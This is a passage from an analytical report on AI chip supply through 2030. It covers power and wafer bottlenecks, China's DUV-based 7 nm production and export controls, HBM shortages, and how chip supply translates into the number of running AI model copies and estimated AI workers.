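The amount of power involved is significant but not enormous. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs and needs up to 142 kilowatts. Assuming a rack costs about $4 million, $3 billion buys 750 racks, which need a little over 100 megawatts. Over a year that comes to about 1.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Only some of Amazon's racks are waiting for power, but other companies may have the same problem.

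Construction delays also suggest that power and buildings could become the limit. By June 2026, builders had started on only half of the American data centres due to open that year, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from a few AI companies, and that there are limits to how fast those companies can build data centres.

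Chipmakers dispute that power is the main problem. Wei asked cloud companies about power before TSMC set its budget for 2026. They told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery. TSMC has since sent teams to check construction and electricity at American data centres. In October, Wei said the teams' reports were good, and TSMC still saw more demand than it could supply, according to 张. SK Hynix expects cloud companies to have secured more than twice as much power capacity in 2027 as in 2026.

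TSMC and SK Hynix benefit when customers believe chips are scarce. But TSMC would lose billions if it built fabs for data centres that never opened, so it has good reason to check carefully. The cloud companies' answer to Wei is harder to judge, because a customer that wants more chips has little reason to tell its supplier that it might not be able to use them.

Memory prices were still rising quickly in the autumn of 2026, which supports the chipmakers' view. If electricity were the main limit everywhere, unused accelerators would pile up, companies would order fewer, and memory prices would fall. The rising rent for older GPUs, which SemiAnalysis reported in March, is weaker evidence. Those GPUs already have a building and electricity, so their rent would rise in either kind of shortage.

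A company can also be short of chips and power at the same time, because the smallest-input rule applies to each data centre separately. Suppose it has one site with power for 100 racks and another with power for 40, and it receives 60 racks for the first and 80 for the second. It has enough power in total for all 140 racks, but only 100 can run because the first site is short of chips and the second is short of power. It can move the 40 spare racks to the first site only if that site also has the right cooling and network equipment.

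For 2026 and 2027, the stronger evidence is that 3 nm wafers and memory limit the world's supply of new accelerators, while delays in getting power keep some of them from being switched on on schedule. Power could become the main limit from 2028, when TSMC expects its output to rise substantially. Data centres will then need enough new electricity each year to run a much larger supply of chips, and a delay that now holds up a few warehouses of racks could affect a large part of a year's production.

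## Making advanced chips without EUV, in China and on older processes

Although ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes 7 nm chips using DUV machines and multiple patterning. Foundries elsewhere could use the same method to make accelerators on older 7 nm lines if 3 nm wafers or EUV machines stay scarce. In both cases, the logic wafers are easier to get than the HBM that must go with them.

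### How DUV reaches 7 and 5 nm

An immersion DUV machine prints lines with a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure, but the finest wires have a pitch of about 40 nm at the 7 nm node and under 30 nm at 5 nm. Fabs can halve the printed pitch with self-aligned double patterning. The fab trims the printed lines to a width of 20 nm, coats them with a film 20 nm thick, and then removes the lines. The film that was on their sides remains as thin walls with a pitch of 40 nm. The fab then uses one or more extra masks to cut the walls wherever the circuit needs a gap, and etches the remaining pattern into the layer below. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab treats the walls as it did the printed lines, using a thinner film, before making the cuts. This reduces the pitch to 20 nm.

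CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, says quadruple patterning gives it a half-pitch of 11.95 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). That is slightly finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. The starting lines need a half-pitch of only 4 × 11.95 ≈ 48 nm, which an immersion DUV machine can print easily. DUV can therefore print lines fine enough for a 5 nm chip. Logic is harder to make this way than memory because its wires end at irregular places, and each end needs a cut.

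The two walls beside a line cannot be misaligned with each other, but the gaps between walls are uneven if the lines are the wrong width. If the lines are 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Quadruple patterning repeats the process, which adds another round of errors.

The cuts also have to line up with the walls. If the walls and gaps are equally wide and a cut is as wide as the pitch, the cut can be off by a quarter of the pitch before it damages the next wall. That is 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch and 7 nm at a 28 nm pitch. Cuts too close together for one exposure need separate masks.

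| Method for one dense layer | Finest pitch | Typical masks, with cuts | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DUV exposure | about 80 nm | 1 | Blurred image |
| Self-aligned double patterning | about 40 nm | 2–3 | Line width, misplaced cuts |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | about 20 nm | 3–5 | The same errors over two rounds, with more cuts |
| One EUV exposure | about 26 nm | 1 | Too few photons |

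Fabs often allow about a day per mask layer, so 20 more masks would keep a wafer in the factory almost three weeks longer. They also make the mask set more expensive. If each extra mask added 0.005 fatal defects per cm², the 20 masks would add 0.1, and the simple yield formula says that a 700 mm² die would lose half its yield:

exp(−7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.50.

These defect figures are illustrative. TrendForce (2026) also lists harder alignment and lower yields as drawbacks of making 7 nm chips with DUV. But DUV does not make low yields inevitable at this node. TSMC's first 7 nm process used no EUV, and TSMC used it to make Nvidia's A100, an 826 mm² GPU, in volume. SMIC has less experience, and export controls also restrict its access to some equipment other than EUV.

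SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, has a transistor density similar to that of TSMC's 6 nm process, according to TrendForce (2025), so it is closer to an improved 7 nm process than to TSMC's 5 nm. The Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when Huawei launched it in late 2025. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites SemiAnalysis' judgement that the chip performed like the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

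### How much SMIC and Huawei produce

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a capacity of fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for the whole country, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

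UBS estimates that all Chinese lines at 28/22 nm and below can start 30,000–50,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must make considerably fewer. SemiAnalysis may be counting installed capacity and Nikkei may be counting actual output, but nobody outside SMIC can check. Even the highest estimate for 2026 is about a sixth of the 360,000 leading-edge wafers a month that TSMC makes, judging by its revenue.

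China wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources also mention a target of another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). A second foundry group, Hua Hong, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) forecasts only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

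Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator combines two large dies. TechNode (2025) reports that the bank Mizuho estimated its yield at around 30%. A wafer holds about 76 dies of 700 mm². If 30% of them work, a wafer provides about 23 good dies, enough for 11 accelerators.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). At 23 good dies per wafer, 1.6 million dies would take about 70,000 wafers a year, or 5,800 a month. SMIC could spare that many even if Nikkei's low figure is right, although Huawei's phone processors compete for the same production lines.

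Estimates of Huawei's actual output measure different things:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, accelerators | 507,000 | 805,000 | – |
| Mizuho, accelerators | – | 700,000 | – |
| Bloomberg, 910C only | – | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| JP Morgan, dies made in China | – | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |

SemiAnalysis' figures, which The Decoder reports, include older single-die Ascends and accelerators built from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC despite export controls. JP Morgan leaves that stockpile out, according to 3DTested. If JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 is right, Chinese fabs made only about half the dies in Huawei's plan.

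### Why HBM limits Huawei more than wafers do

Chinese companies bought about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the United States restricted sales, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.4 million chips. At 600,000 chips a year, it would last less than two and a half years, and other Chinese designers need HBM too.

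No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like the older HBM3. By September, Huawei and three other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

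CXMT has plenty of wafers. It runs three fabs that can each make around 100,000 a month. Suppose it used 20,000 of these for HBM, with 500 dies on each wafer, a total yield of 25% and 8 dies in a stack. It would make

20,000 × 500 × 0.25 / 8 ≈ 310,000 stacks a month,

enough for about 470,000 accelerators a year at eight stacks each. SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple that. These assumptions leave out the logic die at the base of each stack and any shortage of stacking equipment. Still, the calculation suggests that HBM could hold China back for a few years without doing so permanently.

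Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's share includes accelerators that use stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM or slower types of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese HBM production grows towards 2030.

### Imported DUV machines and China's own

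Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that all of China's 7 and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are probably in use, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Suppose a 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, and a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 90% of the time. One machine can then support

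200 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 / 40 ≈ 39,000 wafers a year,

or about 3,300 a month. A hundred such machines could support more than 300,000 wafers a month. Many of the installed machines make memory or older chips, and fabs need much other equipment as well. But China already has enough DUV machines for far more advanced wafers than it makes today, as long as it can keep them running.

A Shanghai company, Aishengna, has begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Dylan Patel is sure that China will have a fully domestic DUV machine by 2030. He guesses that China could make around 100 a year by then, but calls that "a shot in the dark".

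China is much further from making its own EUV machines. In early 2025 a state project in Shenzhen finished a prototype that produces EUV light, but by December it had not made a working chip. Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers built it, partly with components from old ASML machines. Its builders have struggled to get optics as precise as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

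Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, showed an EUV light source in the autumn of 2026 and claims that it produces more than 15 watts. ASML had sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. A 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer at the same dose. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure the light at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb part of it.

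Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Dylan Patel is more optimistic but expects only a few working machines by 2030. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can move faster because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's parts. Even so, Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to add much to output before the mid-2030s. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Huawei executive confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date.

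### Which controls apply

The United States and the Netherlands control different parts of the chain.

| Item | Main rule | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands blocked the first sale to China in 2019 | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | The Netherlands has required export licences for the better models since 2023 and for some older ones since 2024 | US bill to stop new sales and servicing; Dutch government opposes it |
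| AI accelerators | The US has required licences above performance thresholds since October 2022 | US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, then allowed them again, and later allowed the H200 |
| Foundry services | Foundries may not make controlled AI chips for China without a licence | Since 2025 the US has presumed that chips at 16/14 nm or below are controlled AI chips |
| HBM | The US has restricted sales to China since December 2024 | None; Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still may not sell it there |

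Chinese buyers found a way around each rule, at least for a time. They bought large numbers of DUV machines before restrictions could tighten. Huawei got its TSMC dies through an intermediary, the chip designer Sophgo, and TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean HBM when it took apart the 910C, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The 2025 foundry rule makes it harder to use an intermediary this way again. Chinese designers also buy HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price.

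China's legal imports of accelerators have been small. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, but by then Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The first H200 shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, could bring the largest change. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. After that, the US government could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Under the bill, ASML could no longer sell machines to China or maintain, repair or update those already there. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH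 act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### Whether the controls hold China back

People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They have a reason to blame delays on the restrictions, but the prices of HBM and Chinese accelerators also point to a real shortage. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, yet the company cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Without the controls, China could have bought EUV machines, HBM and Nvidia's best GPUs.

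Critics argue that the same restrictions gave Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. A Chinese foundry has little reason to help a start-up improve a machine that is worse than ASML's unless it fears losing access to ASML's. ASML's finance chief has warned that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. Chinese chipmakers that lost ASML's maintenance service might also take their machines apart and copy them. ASML has limited means to stop this. Its patents apply only where they were granted, and a former engineer still operates in Beijing despite losing an $845 million trade-secrets case to the company.

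China would have tried to become self-sufficient even without export controls. It announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, years before the main controls, and in 2019 it began an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad. The controls probably sped up this effort, but so far China has lost more computing power because of them than it has gained. Domestic DUV machines have barely entered production, and domestic HBM has very low yields, while the shortage is already large. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese suppliers catch up.

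The controls have worked best on EUV machines and HBM, which are hard to copy. They have worked less well on DUV machines, because China had time to stockpile them. Stopping repairs could still reduce output, since stockpiled machines need spare parts. But it would also give Chinese engineers their strongest reason yet to learn to make those parts. Beijing has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

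### Whether other foundries could return to 7 nm

Companies outside China could also make accelerators on 7 nm lines. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel in March 2026, argued that this could relieve an EUV shortage. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. He put the newer B100 at a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many, but part of that gain comes from better design, which Nvidia could also use at 7 nm. He guessed that TSMC makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and a similar number at 7 nm. Even if a 7 nm wafer were worth half as much as a 3 nm one, he thought the 7 nm wafers might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

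His guess about 7 nm capacity looks reasonable. The node brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If all of TSMC's revenue came from wafers and a 7 nm wafer sold for $10,000, the company made about 155,000 7 nm wafers a month.

The deduction of half is too small, though. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on its die, and Rubin has 336 billion on two. Nvidia would need about six large 7 nm dies to match the transistor count of one Rubin GPU, or three times the wafer area. At 155,000 wafers a month, TSMC would make 1.86 million a year. Dylan Patel's count of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm per gigawatt then gives

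1,860,000 / 3 / 55,000 ≈ 11 gigawatts a year

of Rubin-class computing. Even without dividing by three, the total would be only 34 gigawatts. And 7 nm chips use more electricity for the same work, so they would fill more data-centre capacity than that.

Dylan Patel objected that Dwarkesh Patel's comparison left out the time chips spend exchanging data. A large AI model runs on many GPUs at once. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, spread one model across 160 of them. He gave rough speeds for moving data, which show how much distance matters:

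| Where the data moves | Speed | Time to move 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Within a chip | tens of terabytes a second or more | about 0.02 ms at 50 TB/s |
| Between chips in a rack | about 1 terabyte a second | 1 ms |
| Between racks | about 100 gigabytes a second | 10 ms |

Older nodes fit less computing on each chip, so more data has to cross the slow connections between chips. As evidence, he cited a 20-fold gap between Blackwell and Hopper when running DeepSeek's and Kimi's models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Blackwell's raw speed is only two or three times Hopper's.

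This example does not support his argument, because both chips use 4 nm-class processes and hardly any of the gap can come from the node. The gap comes from how Nvidia built the systems. A standard Hopper server directly links 8 GPUs, while a Blackwell rack links 72. Nvidia could give a new 7 nm accelerator many of the same connections. The ratio also applies to only one output speed and could be much smaller at lower speeds.

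Comparing the A100 with the H100 also suggests that design matters more than the node. The two chips have almost the same die area, and the H100 has 1.5 times as many transistors but performs 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second. Some of the gain beyond the extra transistors comes from higher clock speeds and power, and the newer node helps with both.

Dylan Patel is still right that a 7 nm system would be worse. It would need three times as many dies, with more connections between them, and he says some features of Rubin cannot go back to 7 nm. Packaging more dies together, as Huawei did with the 910C, would help, but designers can do the same at 3 nm. These drawbacks weaken the case for choosing 7 nm over 3 nm, but a company that cannot get 3 nm wafers has to choose between 7 nm chips and no extra chips. Patel accepts that companies may go back to 7 nm if computing becomes valuable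 enough.

For now, the memory shortage is the stronger objection. Epoch AI found that AI companies already used nearly all the world's HBM in 2025. Additional 7 nm dies would therefore sit unused until more memory was available. Dwarkesh Patel suggested using ordinary DRAM for AI agents that work unattended, which might not need fast answers. Dylan Patel replied that Anthropic could already run its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but does not offer this because customers want fast models.

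A return to 7 nm would make more sense around 2030 if EUV machines became the main limit and memory makers had caught up. If all logic were made with DUV, a gigawatt would need only the 0.85 million EUV passes for its DRAM, compared with about 2 million in total now. But 100 gigawatts a year would take about 1.4 million wafers a month at 7 nm, nine times TSMC's present output. Existing 7 nm lines could therefore add useful supply, but replacing most 3 nm production would require many new fabs.

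### China's possible share by 2030

China's share of new AI computing in 2030 depends mostly on whether its foundries meet their targets. Suppose they use half of their advanced wafers for AI, each wafer carries a third as many transistors as a 3 nm wafer, and yields are half as high as TSMC's. At 55,000 wafers of TSMC quality per gigawatt, the results are:

| Advanced wafers a month in China | Rubin-class output a year | Share of world output |
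|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 2.7 GW | 2–4% |
| 600,000 | 11 GW | 7–15% |

The shares are based on EUV fabs elsewhere adding 60 to 150 gigawatts of chips a year, the range that ASML's plans allow. The higher row shows China's share if it meets the full 2030 target reported by Nikkei. That is very unlikely, since it would require an increase of 30 times or more from early 2026. A share below 5% seems more plausible. It could be lower if foreign designers improve their chips faster, or higher if SMIC's yields catch up. China could use a larger share than it makes by importing chips or renting them abroad.

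A shortage of memory could also reduce the total. By Dylan Patel's count of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 2.7 gigawatts would take about 38,000 wafers a month for a year. If CXMT's yield stayed at 25% while the foreign makers in his count reached 70%, CXMT would need about 107,000 wafers a month, slightly more than one of its present fabs can make.

Dylan Patel thinks that fast AI progress would favour the United States and slow progress would favour China. He put OpenAI's computing capacity at about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 10 each by the end of 2027. If their models earn enough, the revenue will pay for more data centres, and Chinese companies will not have the chips to keep up. Chinese companies would also find it harder to train their models on the output of American ones, because US companies increasingly sell finished work and hide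 the reasoning behind it.

If AI earns less than investors expect, China will have more time to build a complete supply chain of its own. TSMC and ASML depend on commercial orders, so they will probably expand more slowly, while the Chinese government could keep paying for unprofitable factories. Dylan Patel expects China to increase production greatly over the next five to ten years, but says forecasts for 2035 are very uncertain.

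How slow AI progress would have to be for China to catch up depends on the equipment it lacks. Better HBM and more DUV wafers could narrow the gap before 2030. ASML took five to seven years, by one estimate, to get from a working EUV machine to mass production. If China has its first working machines in 2030 and takes as long, it will not make many chips with them until 2035 to 2037.

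## From chip supply to the number of running AI systems

A gigawatt of AI data centres can power about 6,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, if each rack draws 142 kilowatts and cooling and other equipment add a fifth to that. Those racks could run from about 2 million to 70 million copies of the same large model, depending mostly on how much text each copy has to hold in memory. Chip supply therefore limits the number of AI systems, but the number of systems each chip can run varies a great deal.

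### Copying a model and running it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion of them. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 500 GB and fit on an ordinary disk. Dylan Patel puts the speed of moving data between racks at 100 GB a second. A data centre could copy the file in five seconds at that speed.

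A duplicate on a disk does no work. To use it, the owner has to load the weights into accelerators, which then do billions of calculations for every token the model reads or writes. Engineers call this inference, to distinguish it from training. Many running copies can share one set of weights in memory, each with its own task. Their number is

running copies = chips × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per copy.

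As an illustration, suppose a company has a million accelerators and uses half of them for inference. Each accelerator produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each copy writes 50. The company can then run

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 10 million copies.

These are round numbers, and they hold only if every chip is always busy. Most people work during the day, so an operator with enough chips for the busiest hour has idle chips at night.

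The two speeds in the formula also affect each other. To write one token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Chips running a single copy spend nearly all their time on this reading, but one reading can serve hundreds of copies at once, so running copies together raises total output. Once there are so many copies that the calculations take longer than the reading, adding more only slows each one down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts that point at about 870 users for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs with short inputs. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) treats the choice of how many copies to run together as a trade-off between the speed of each copy and the cost per token.

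Running copies of a model faster can greatly reduce the total output of the chips they run on. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives an example of 1,000 large inference chips of a kind he expects in 2027. These chips could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies run at 30 times the speed, but together they write only 1.35 million tokens a second, compared with about 20 million for the slower ones.

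### Memory for weights and working context

Each copy also needs memory of its own. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new word. This store, the KV cache, holds the copy's working context. It sets a second limit:

running copies ≤ (total memory − weights) / working context per copy.

Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that each token of context takes about 35 kilobytes of memory, so a context of 8,000 tokens takes 280 MB and one of 128,000 takes 4.5 GB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of HBM. The weights take up 0.5 TB, which leaves space for about 46,000 copies with 8,000-token contexts but only 2,900 with 128,000-token contexts.

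With long contexts, the rack usually runs out of memory speed before it runs out of space, because it has to read a copy's entire context for each token that copy writes. On paper a GB200 rack reads 576 TB a second. Epoch found that real systems achieve about 30% of the rated speed, which is 173 TB. If every copy writes 35 tokens a second, the rack can read 4.9 TB per round of tokens, including the weights:

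(4.9 TB − 0.5 TB) / 4.5 GB ≈ 980 copies,

or about 14 per GPU. A common technique can improve on this. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its memory less often. Epoch puts the gain at about threefold when reading is the limit, which would bring the rack close to the 2,900 copies that fit in its memory.

The number of copies that fit in memory depends on the model's design as well as its size. Dean allows 25 GB for a context of 20,000 tokens, about 36 times as much memory per token as Kimi uses, because Kimi compresses its context. With Kimi's compression, the memory that holds 440 of Dean's copies could hold nearly 16,000.

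AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, make the memory limit more important. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the seven-day average of token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people in August 2026. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text that the model had already processed and stored. Storing this text avoids repeating calculations but takes up memory.

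Operators can move some of this text out of HBM and into ordinary DRAM or solid-state disks, as in systems described by SemiAnalysis. An agent waiting for a program to finish needs no accelerator until it resumes, so a company could have many more agents in progress than its chips can run at once.

### The example with 2026 figures

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 GPUs could produce if all 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. It modelled the calculations and memory traffic step by step, then adjusted the result to fit 111 benchmark runs of the previous version, Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. For a GB200 rack with short inputs, the adjustment lowered the estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per GPU. The adjusted figure is still an extrapolation, because the fastest benchmark runs used far fewer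 GPUs than a full rack.

The table applies Epoch's estimates to the example of a million accelerators, with half on inference and 50 tokens a second per copy.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | World output per second | Output per GPU per second | Running copies in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 5,900 tokens | 59 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 1,800 tokens | 18 million |
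| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 150 tokens | 1.5 million |

Context length alone changes the estimated number of copies by a factor of 40. Doubling the speed of each copy roughly halves the number. If the model used ten times as many weights for each token, the estimate in the first row would fall to about 6 million copies. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and Epoch guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026. The same chips would therefore probably run fewer copies of the best American systems.

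The estimate in the bottom row, however, is too low for most agents. Epoch treats every request as new, so the model rereads all 128,000 tokens before it writes the next 1,000. If the agent's context is already in memory, the reading-speed calculation gives about 660 copies per rack at 50 tokens a second, or 4.6 million in the example. These figures exclude the time to process new input, such as the output of a program the agent ran.

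Real performance may also fall short of any such model's predictions. Epoch later built an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, with 262,000 tokens of stored context per request. When Epoch tested the index on the newer Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures the number of agents more directly by replaying real coding-agent sessions and counting how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

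### Installed chips and annual output

A company that has just trained a new system can start running a large number of copies the same day, because it already owns or rents the training chips. Training takes about three times as many calculations per token as inference. If a company trained a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same chips at the same efficiency could run

3 × D / (T × tokens per second per copy)

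copies. For 30 trillion tokens and 100 days, that comes to about 208,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out, since a larger one needs more calculations for both. Inference usually makes poorer use of the chips, so 50,000 to 100,000 copies may be more realistic. The company also has other chips, and can use those too.

After that first day, the number of copies grows only as fast as three things allow:

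growth in copies = growth in chip capacity × growth in efficiency × growth in the share used for inference.

In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

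Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents. In Epoch's model, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s for running agents, because it has more and faster memory and better connections to other chips.

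Such a jump is unlikely to happen every year. In Epoch's model, the next one, from GB300 to Rubin, is about 2.2-fold per GPU. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total will probably grow more slowly from now on.

Sales have grown so fast that most of the world's AI computing power is new. If sales rise 2.5-fold every year and few chips go out of use, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of the total. If sales then stopped growing because fabs had reached their limits, the total would still rise by 60% the next year and 38% the year after. A limit on annual output therefore slows the growth in running copies over several years rather than stopping it at once.

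In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google. These are equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about an eighth of the January total.

Shifting chips from other uses to inference can increase the number of running AI systems only once. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power for inference. If OpenAI stopped all training and experiments, it could run about 2.3 times as many copies, but it would develop no new models. Companies outside AI research have more room to switch, because they use many accelerators for tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

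The EUV ceiling for 2030, 60 to 150 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, gives a rough upper limit on later growth. If half of that capacity were used for inference, at the efficiency of the 2025 racks, it could add 170 to 430 million copies of Kimi K2.6 a year, each with 128,000 tokens of stored context. Better chips and software would raise that number, and larger models would lower it.

### Published estimates of the AI workforce

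Estimates of how many AI workers could exist differ partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Chips it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Workers with human output | 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million |
| Dean, April 2025 | 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2027 | Copies at 230 to 430 tokens a second | 300,000 to 600,000 |
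| Epoch AI, October 2026 | All memory shipped through 2027 | Agents running at once | 33 to 171 million frontier agents, or billions on efficient open models |

To estimate the number of digital workers, Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated each day. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message counts suggested about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion, equivalent to 4.4 million copies of the model each generating 50 tokens a second around the clock.

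Epoch then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would lower the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's estimate of 7 million combines both methods, and its wide range mostly reflects uncertainty about this conversion.

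A third method gives a much lower number. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as some researchers assume, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains. That method assumes an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, which clearly isn't true of translation or short programming tasks. Epoch counted only tasks that AI could already do, so none of the three estimates means that AI could replace that many employees.

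Dean's numbers look small beside Epoch's because he reserves only 6% of one company's computing power for AI researchers and runs them very fast. He describes the early 2027 copies as thinking about 20 times as fast as a person, so 300,000 of them would do as much thinking as 6 million people. For the end of 2027, his table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, while his summary gives about a million at 500 words a second. He calls the parts about company behaviour a best guess and says they depend heavily on the scenario.

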